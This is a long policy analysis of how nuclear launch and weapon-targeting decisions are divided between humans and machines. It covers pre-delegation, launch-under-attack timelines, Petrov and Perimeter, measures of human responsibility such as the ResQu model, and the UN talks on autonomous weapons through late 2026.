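President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with the problem by delegating in advance. From 1956 he allowed the military to use nuclear weapons in air defence of the United States without asking him first. In 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and by the end of 1959 he had approved instructions that let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if there was no time or no means to get a decision from the president. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his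 own initiative if he could not reach the White House. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, nonetheless kept versions of the arrangement. Documents proving the delegation became public only in the 1990s.

Britain still uses a different solution. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, who are to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The leader does decide, but before any war has begun and without knowing anything about it.

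These cases count against the premise that nuclear use is naturally one act. For years the American government said that only one person could order nuclear use when in fact several could, so the decision failed the test of having an authoriser whom others could identify. Foreign governments that believed this were wrong and had no way to check. Delegation of this kind would not breach a pledge like the one Biden and Xi made, since the commanders are human.

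### A launch under attack, step by step

A state that launches under attack fires its land-based missiles after it detects an incoming strike and before the warheads arrive. Su and colleagues note that people often call this "launch on warning". The US government prefers "launch under attack" for a launch based on warnings from several independent sensors, but Su and colleagues find that term misleading because no warhead would have exploded yet.

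Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The precise procedures for responding are secret, but former officials and launch officers have described them often enough to estimate roughly how long they take.

1. Sensors, minutes 0 to 2. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rockets within about a minute. Ground radars can confirm the attack only later, once the missiles have risen far enough above the horizon.
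2. Warning assessment, minutes 2 to 5. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado judge whether the data show a real attack, and report how confident they are.
3. Conference, from about minute 5. The Pentagon's command centre connects the president with the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and with any advisers it can reach. The president does not need their agreement.
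4. Prepared options, from about minute 7. The president hears a short list of strike plans that military planners wrote long before the crisis.
5. Order, by about minute 15. The president chooses a plan and reads out an identifying code. The command centre turns the choice into a short coded message and sends it to the crews.
6. Execution, minutes 15 to 20. Crews check the message against codes in their safes, and pairs of officers turn their keys. The land-based missiles can leave within a few minutes, and nobody can call them back.

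The president has perhaps six to ten minutes to think, and less if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast. Neighbouring states may have almost no time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

By minute 10, other people and machines have already settled much of the decision. Sensors have supplied the picture, officers have assigned it a level of confidence, and planners have fixed the list of plans. The president can still choose whether to fire, which plan to use, and whether to wait for more information at the risk of losing the missiles. The final act clearly passes the test of weight when the president refuses, because a refusal stops the launch.

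A president's "yes" matters less than a "no". A president who approves the recommended plan because of a false warning adds little to the error, because although a different president might not have launched the missiles, a better warning system would have meant that no one called the president at all.

Launch under attack is also the extreme case. In other crises, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate, as the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A president considering using a nuclear weapon first in a conventional war would have time to question the intelligence and reject every option on the menu. That decision would be much closer to what people imagine when they hear the pledge.

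### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system, Oko, reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had shown nothing. Investigators traced the fault to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

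Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons. He decided whether to report a warning as real, a step that comes before the launch decision and the kind of job that the narrow pledges leave open to software.

The episode is weaker evidence than it seems in the popular version, in which one man saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would probably have waited for other confirmation before ordering a launch. Petrov's judgment, made with little time at a tense moment in the Cold War, still kept a false alarm from going up the chain of command as a real one.

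In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Russian officers have since said that it still operates. By most accounts, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

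People who worked on Perimeter said that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If so, a human remained in the loop, but it is much harder to say which human made the decision. The leader who switched the system on did not order a strike, and the officers in the bunker, with no outside contact and very little information beyond the sensor readings, could hardly judge whether a strike still made sense.

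Yet Perimeter may have made the leader's decision safer, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. So a state can automate part of the process to give a human more time, and a ban on all automation in NC3 would forbid that along with more dangerous uses.

### Where AI fits into the process

Su and colleagues group the existing and potential uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications under three headings, all of which come before the order to use the weapons. In strategic warning, a program could search satellite and radar data for launches. In targeting, it could find and track an enemy's mobile missiles and improve weapon guidance. In decision support, it could summarise information and recommend actions.

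Much of American nuclear command and control lies outside the order to use the weapons. Shanahan lists five functions from American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once a decision is made. The air force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Shanahan writes that people portray nuclear use as "a singular, dramatic decision", when it is meant to be the end of a long process.

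It is unclear how much AI these systems already contain. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang state that China, Russia and the United States are installing AI-powered data analysis and decision support in both their nuclear and conventional command systems. Ten months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would influence NC3 indirectly through neighbouring systems. They may be defining NC3 differently, and neither source lists the systems in a way that would settle the question.

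Warning of a nuclear attack is difficult for machine learning because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Klare and Liang describe a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks. It might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, and then classify a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one.

Su and colleagues found that states that promise human control have not fully spelled out which of these jobs must stay human. Even a firm statement can rest on a temporary reason. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said it was "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons because the technology had not been fully studied. He also said that such powerful weapons need constant human attention, a reason that would still hold if the technology improved.

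### Critics of the human final act

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop addresses the science-fiction danger of a machine seizing control of the weapons, but not the likelier dangers. Those can mislead even a person who has full authority to say no. AI models produce false information that sounds certain, people cannot easily see how the models reach their conclusions, and hackers can corrupt them. Operators may also trust the output too much, or distrust it when it is right.

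Saltini and Pan would rather have states limit the probability of an accidental launch, much as regulators limit the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest something like one accidental launch in ten million years. To estimate that probability, analysts would start from a possible fault and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails.

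Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a warning system produces false threat data once every ten years. Automatic checks miss one such error in 100, the duty officer misses one in 100 of those the checks miss, and the president acts on one in ten of those the officer misses. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million, which is ten times the suggested limit. If the officer learns to trust the software and misses one error in five, the risk rises to one in 50,000, even though there is still a human in the loop.

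The proposal is more convincing as a criticism of the formula than as a replacement for it. Nobody has good data on how often presidents would act on false warnings, and the president's and the officer's chances of error are not independent if they are looking at the same faulty display. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence, but think that trying would show how little the pledges guarantee. They also object that nobody can verify a promise of human control, but nobody could verify their threshold either, since no nuclear power is going to show a rival the failure rates of its warning system.

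Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, an effort to use AI on military imagery, worries more about influence that leaders do not notice. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment that feeds into a briefing and then shapes a nuclear option, by which point no one remembers that a model was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He also insists that the launch decision itself must stay human, and calls the automation of launch authority one of the gravest risks and "relatively easy to proscribe". An easy rule for the launch order and a long list of studies for everything else is what we would expect from the discreteness argument.

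Some governments object to the formula for another reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states said privately that a focus on human control might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the 2023 American declaration. These officials would have raised the same objection to a narrower sentence, since its breadth was not their main concern.

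The case for keeping the final act in human hands anyway is that it rules out a fully automatic Perimeter and means nothing is launched if the machinery fails or nobody answers. This doesn't protect against a misled president, but it requires little of states and doesn't prevent them from doing more. Klare and Liang call the human in the loop "a starting point" and want every nuclear power to affirm it. The critics' best answer is that a popular but weak promise can use up the political will for a stronger one. So far there is little evidence either way.

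Klare and Liang also propose a firebreak, in which states would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use and require a person to carry information from one to the other. In effect, this would make the job Petrov did a second distinct act, performed by a known officer and logged with a time, so negotiators could name a step before the order itself in an agreement. The officer would need a source of information other than the software, as Petrov had with his radars, to check a warning rather than just sign off on it.

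## How a targeting decision is spread between sensor and weapon

The firebreak that Klare and Liang propose needs only one gap, between the warning of an attack and the order to launch. An air strike involves more jobs, and people in several of them could reasonably claim to have made the decision. Western armed forces divide a strike into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table follows a strike on a lorry that might be carrying rockets.

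| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | What later stages can hardly reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors, an analyst or a program | That the lorry deserves a closer look | Anything that nobody flagged |
| Fix | Analysts using other intelligence | Where the lorry is and what it carries | The label, since later stages seldom see all the evidence |
| Track | A drone crew or software | That the lorry on the screen is still the same one | A mix-up with another lorry |
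| Target | A commander with legal and weapons advisers | Whether to attack, and with what | The choice of weapon, once an aircraft has taken off with it |
| Engage | A pilot, an operator or the weapon itself | Whether to fire now | The attack, unless the operator can steer the weapon away |
| Assess | Analysts studying images | Whether to attack again | Deaths that the images don't show |

Until someone fires, people at any stage can stop the attack, but they can't easily correct an earlier stage's mistakes. A pilot several kilometres up can break off if a school bus pulls up beside the target lorry, but probably can't tell that the tubes on the lorry are drainpipes rather than weapons.

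There are also two candidates for the final act: the commander's approval and the release of the weapon. Nuclear crews also turn keys after an order, but nobody expects them to judge whether the target is the right one. A drone crew should hold fire if children walk up to a targeted lorry, so the last person in the targeting chain still has a decision to make.

### Planned and sudden attacks

When an attack is planned over days or weeks, most of the choices come before this chain begins. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes a six-phase NATO process in which all the stages from find to assess belong to the fifth phase. Merel Ekelhof, then a legal researcher working on a commission from the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. Her account therefore goes beyond the manuals, but it covers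 only Western practice.

The process starts when the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. In the first phase, a joint force commander turns the council's guidance into military objectives.

In the second phase, staff develop individual targets. They study how an enemy system works as a whole, check the intelligence, and test each target against the law and the rules of engagement. Studying one system can take months. To attack an oil refinery, for example, planners need someone who knows refineries, because a bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers people nearby and ruins the plant. A board that includes legal and political advisers then reviews the targets with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

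Specialists next match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth phase, the commander gives final approval and assigns each target to the air, land, sea or special forces. Those forces plan their missions in the fifth phase, repeating much of the earlier work in more detail, and then carry them out. In the sixth phase, staff assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

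So by the time a crew takes off, the council has decided and the commander has then decided twice. If the target is a bridge, the crew members check that they have found the right one and that nothing important has changed, but they do not reconsider whether destroying it is worthwhile.

Attacks on targets that appear suddenly, which the military calls dynamic targeting, go through the same steps in much less time. In a typical case like the lorry, nobody has spent months studying the target, and the commander who approves the strike may be hearing about it for the first time. The commander therefore depends more on what analysts and software supply, and has less time to question it.

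These attacks are common. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or, at most, weeks. After that, forces mostly react to events. A promise that "a human approves every target" would cover both the bridge and the lorry, but the two approvals would have little in common.

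### Where the decision to kill lies

Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the process, so governments that look only at the weapon miss most of it. In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" for what a weapon itself does in selecting and attacking targets. Ekelhof replies that staff select targets in several phases, long before anyone launches a weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, an estimate she does not vouch for.

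On this view, unarmed software can matter as much as an armed drone. A program that selects which footage analysts see, or labels a figure as a combatant, influences which targets reach the commander's list. Ekelhof's main example is Project Maven, whose first task was to process drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Monitoring one drone's video took at least three people, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the footage. Much of the footage the software examines would otherwise go unwatched, which is a fair argument for using it. But people later in the targeting process depend on its output, and Ekelhof warns that responsibility may shift to superiors or developers, or to nobody.

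According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, many people believe the targeting decision is made in the last step, though CNA disagrees. Ekelhof reports that most political and military leaders regard letting machines authorise killing as "a bridge too far".

There are good reasons for the belief. An attack can be reversed until someone fires, because a commander can take a target off a list and a wrong label kills nobody by itself. The person who fires also has the latest view of the scene. If a dozen people each contribute a little to a strike that goes wrong, each can blame the others, whereas a rule about the last step identifies one person who must answer for it.

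The best evidence against a rule that covers only the last step is about civilian deaths. After studying recent operations, CNA concluded that a rule about "the trigger pull" would not protect civilians adequately, and recommended safeguards in targeting practice, policy and testing. Ekelhof cites earlier CNA research on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training. This is a strong argument about how to prevent mistakes, but it doesn't settle who decided to kill. If analysts mistake a wedding for a militant gathering, they make the error, but someone else still decides to fire.

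The idea that control is spread out can also justify removing humans from the last step. Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided the states follow steps like NATO's and humans decide when and how to use the weapons. Ekelhof uses the same process to argue for scrutinising more of the chain. Two governments could agree on how targeting works and still disagree about whether a human must approve each attack.

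### An illustrative example in bits

A final approval may settle only a small part of a targeting decision. Suppose that sensors detect 10,000 vehicles and software cuts them to a shortlist of 100. A commander then reviews the shortlist and approves attacks on 90.

One way to compare the two contributions is to measure the narrowing in bits, where each halving of the possibilities counts as one bit.

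- Software: log₂(10,000 ÷ 100) = 6.64 bits
- Commander: log₂(100 ÷ 90) = 0.15 bits
- Total: log₂(10,000 ÷ 90) = 6.80 bits

The commander did about 2 per cent of the narrowing. Replacing the commander would probably change a few targets, while different software could change most of them.

This measure does not count the commander's power to refuse the whole list unless the commander uses it. Removing ten vehicles from the list at random scores the same as removing ten because the commander noticed they were ambulances. A commander who checks all 100 carefully and finds no mistakes scores zero, as does one who signs without reading.

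The software's share also depends on what counts as a candidate. If the sensors had picked up another 90,000 parked cars that the software easily ruled out, the commander's share would drop to 1.5 per cent, even though the commander did the same job. Some of the 6.64 bits credited to the software come from people, such as the officers who defined what counts as a target and the engineers who set the threshold.

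### The ResQu model of human responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a more careful measure of the human share. They work from entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, also measured in bits. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the choice to a human, the formula is:

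human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome for an object, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's verdict on it. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the verdict, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human's share is 0 if the verdict always predicts the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the verdict doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

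In the invented example, the initial uncertainty is about 0.074 bits per vehicle, which is low because very few of the vehicles are attacked. Knowing the shortlist reduces it to about 0.0047 bits. The commander's share is this remainder, about 6 per cent of the initial uncertainty. The next table shows both measures for commanders who approve different numbers of the 100 vehicles.

| Vehicles approved | Commander's share of narrowing | Commander's share by the ResQu formula |
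|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 2% | 6% |
| 50 | 13% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 41% |
| 0 | No value | No value |

The two measures give different percentages but rank the commanders in the same order. Both fail when the commander refuses everything, because there are no attacks left to explain, even though that is when the human has had the most influence.

Douer and Meyer also predict the human share before anyone uses a system, from four inputs: how common real targets are, how well the human can tell them from other objects, how well the machine can, and how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed target. They measure the ability to tell them apart as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a target and the average reading for anything else.

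The human's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as able as the human, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as able. If the two are equally able, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor. It is higher if the human and the machine's designers disagree about costs. With a machine three times as able, the share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold. A commander who worries far more about killing civilians than the designers did has reason to overrule even a very accurate program.

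Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, because the human may contribute very little while taking the blame. That goes somewhat too far, because a veto that a commander uses once in a thousand strikes adds little to the human's average contribution but may prevent the worst strike of the war.

The model also makes the demanding assumptions that the human is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has separate information. It assumes stable conditions too, which are unlikely when an enemy is trying to fool the sensors. Because the model ignores time, it can give a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same share, a limitation Baum and Laux illustrate with the example of a sleeping operator.

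### Tests of the model

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students. The students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was intact or defective. A program showed them a red or green signal as they did so. Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one. Every student worked with both an accurate program and a poor one.

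With the easy task, the students' measured share was 85 per cent with the poor program, against a predicted 87, and 60 per cent with the accurate one, against a predicted 47. With the hard task and the poor program, it was 77 per cent, against a predicted 69. The prediction was far off only for the hard task with the accurate program, where the students should have had a share of 12 per cent but took 46. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by simply obeying the signal. A larger human share meant worse decisions in this case, so increasing it may not improve targeting.

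A second experiment, with 30 students, used two equally able programs, one with a very different threshold for calling an item defective. Across the two experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with what people did and how responsible they felt. Sorting rectangles is very different from approving strikes, though, and the students had no reason to approve recommendations hastily, as military operators are known to do.

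Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether a person's formal role matters. They ran a similar experiment with 400 participants, using an adapted version of an existing model for predicting the human contribution. People contributed less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it advised them, and the results broadly matched the adapted model. The difference between in the loop and on the loop may therefore matter more in practice than Douer and Meyer's first version implied, even when the person stays alert.

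*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which the number of actions people could select affected how accurately they decided. The number of actions also affected how much moral responsibility they assigned to the overseer and to the system, but not to the developer.

These measures describe averages, but an investigator usually wants to know about one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) proposes two measures for single events. One estimates how much the human added to the information behind the decision, and the other estimates how reasonable the human's action was. Either could help show whether a government kept a promise of human control, if it recorded what the operator saw and was willing to release the records.

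### Targeting systems in service

Armed forces automated the first stages of the chain decades ago. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how SAGE, an American air defence system from the late 1950s, combined radar data into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The operators then ordered the attack. Machines did much of the finding, fixing and tracking, and people did the targeting.

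Close-in weapon systems, which ships use to shoot down incoming missiles, can automate the whole targeting chain. Ekelhof lists the American Phalanx, the land-based Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome among defences that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the result by themselves. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), most of the world's navies use close-in weapons, and common definitions of autonomous weapons include them. In fully automatic mode, the crew decides to switch the mode on but does not approve individual shots, and is at most on the loop from then on.

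These weapons do involve a discrete human act, but it comes before there is any particular target. On some aircraft, the crew similarly flicks a "consent" switch at the start of a mission, and the aircraft later releases flares or other countermeasures as soon as it detects jamming. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it involves no elaborate targeting process. A state that wanted a clear line could still keep the decision to activate a weapon in human hands, though this would leave the choice of each target to the machine.

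Attack drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. Heller (2023) says that a human normally supervises the targeting missions of Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, but that it is unclear whether either side has used them fully autonomously. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, increasingly autonomous systems had been widely used in many roles in the war by December 2025.

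## The negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties add a protocol whenever they all agree to restrict another kind of weapon, as they did with incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The parties took up the subject in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, to draft recommendations. The group that met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report (Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*). In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration,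 so delegates could discuss possible rules without first deciding whether states would have to follow them.

### Selecting and attacking

Any rule must describe the weapons it covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, tried to find a discrete act inside the long process from sensor to weapon by focusing on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target.

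Under this approach, what matters is how much the person using the weapon knows, regardless of what the weapon looks like or whether it uses AI. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. A pilot who fires a missile at a lorry knows all three.

Delegates then argued about how many functions the description of these weapons should list. In 2025 the group's draft described weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, where "engage" means attack. Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues of that September's session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Adding it narrows the description, because a weapon has to perform every listed function to count. Suppose an analyst marks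 twenty lorries as enemy vehicles, and a drone later picks one and attacks it. The analyst identified the lorry, so a government could argue that the longer description doesn't cover the drone. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, restored "identify" in his next draft, as Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), it covers lethal combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It leaves out cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

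In den Bosch gave his reading of this description that day, according to an automatic UN transcript. He said that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A weapon also doesn't count as autonomous if people themselves chose the "specific group of targets" it attacks, such as a particular formation. If an officer spots a column of tanks and sends drones against it, the drones fall outside the description. They fall inside it if the officer tells them to attack any tank they find in a valley over the next two hours, because the drones then select which objects to hit.

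The parties therefore gave a fairly clear answer to the boundary problem. A human makes the decision if they choose the actual target and the time, and the machine makes it if the human chooses only a category of target. Agreeing on this took them 12 years of talks, and they called it a working description that they could revise later.

### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Many of the states that want rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to ban those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", which would allow attacks on tanks but not on a house that soldiers are using.

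A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is close to all-or-nothing, like Schelling's "no gas", although a drone that hits a lorry will also kill the driver. A ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear-cut because predictability is a matter of degree. If discreteness helps commitments succeed, the ban on targeting people should have done better, but it did worse. The ICRC's delegate reported broad support within the group for a ban on unpredictable weapons but did not report the same for a ban on targeting people. The most likely reason is that armies would lose more by giving up autonomous attacks on soldiers than by giving up weapons they can't predict.

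The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, shows how the two tiers would work. The first tier would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that could not otherwise be used lawfully. It would also prohibit their use when the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Most of these prohibitions restate existing law.

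In the second tier, they wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful, a compromise between the "appropriate" human judgement of American policy and the "meaningful" human control that campaigners want. States "should" ensure this in several ways:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
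- The system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- The users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself.

None of these measures requires a person to approve an attack. A commander could name tanks as the target, set an area and a time limit, and take no further part in the attack. In den Bosch raised this point with delegates in 2025, when he asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly in some systems, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The text of September 2026 allowed indirect control. At a preparatory meeting a week later, the Italian delegate described control under the text as "exercised directly or indirectly", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference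 of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

The experts agreed that humans must keep control, but they allowed that control to consist of steps taken before the final act. The narrow nuclear pledges, by contrast, protect only the final act.

The September text was also weaker than the drafts before it. It kept the requirement of control and a statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. At the preparatory meeting, the Brazilian delegate regretted the removal of the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the removal of a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland listed predictability, reliability and traceability as missing, all of which had been in the chair's draft of 5 June. Austria blamed last-minute changes on "a few delegations" that it did not name.

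Turkey joined the consensus only after stating its own understanding of the text. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Other parties could accept the same text believing they had agreed to more than that.

### The vote of October 2026

Support for negotiations grew while the draft text got weaker. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 CCW parties, just over half the convention's membership, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

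The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters also took the question there. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

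Earlier resolutions had asked for much less. According to Stop Killer Robots, a few heavily armed states demanded changes in 2024 that greatly reduced the scope of that year's text. The Assembly adopted the mild 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). One of the two votes took place in committee and the other in the full Assembly, so they are not exactly comparable, but asking for negotiations seems to have lost the sponsors almost no votes. Either most governments want a treaty, or many find it easy to vote for one that they expect others to block.

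China's abstention fits its long-standing position. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior (*Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*) that China is deliberately ambiguous. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. In a paper of 4 November, the United States had proposed a non-binding document. The United States argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

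Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a proposal to negotiate a new protocol by a fixed date. They wanted the parties to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of discussing them again first. The table shows the options and the result, which 日本時事新聞 compiled from the conference documents.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
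|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure that week, and Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia causing similar trouble at the 2024 annual meeting, where it insisted on restrictions on observers before it would confirm the rules. The disputes extended beyond autonomous weapons. Excélsior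 reported before the conference that Russia was fighting over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there.

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument by consensus and asked them to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

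The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The parties had already used "elaborate" in December 2021, when they told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2026 the experts' task became writing the instrument itself, after earlier work on measures and then on elements.

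Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

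The ICRC had tried to prevent the group of experts from getting a new mandate. In September, its delegate repeatedly told the preparatory meeting that the existing mandate was finished, but the parties gave the group a new one.

### Undefined terms or a free hand

The opponents' own statements support two explanations, one of which is the boundary problem. Russia's 2024 complaint about undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" fits this explanation, and the long argument over "identify" shows how hard it was to agree on the boundaries of the decision. American delegates said in September 2026 that the group still needed time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. A government that is unsure what a treaty would cover has a good reason not to sign it.

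However, two months after the parties agreed on a description of the weapons, the United States still opposed binding rules, even though its delegate had just welcomed the description as something that had "long eluded us". If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, the American position should have softened at least a little. A defender of the boundary explanation can reply that the description was easy to accept because no rule yet depended on it. The experts also left open the harder question of how much control is enough.

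Russia's position is difficult to explain in this way. At the preparatory meeting its delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law, and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". That arrangement would leave the term permanently undefined, whereas a government troubled by the lack of a definition would normally ask for one.

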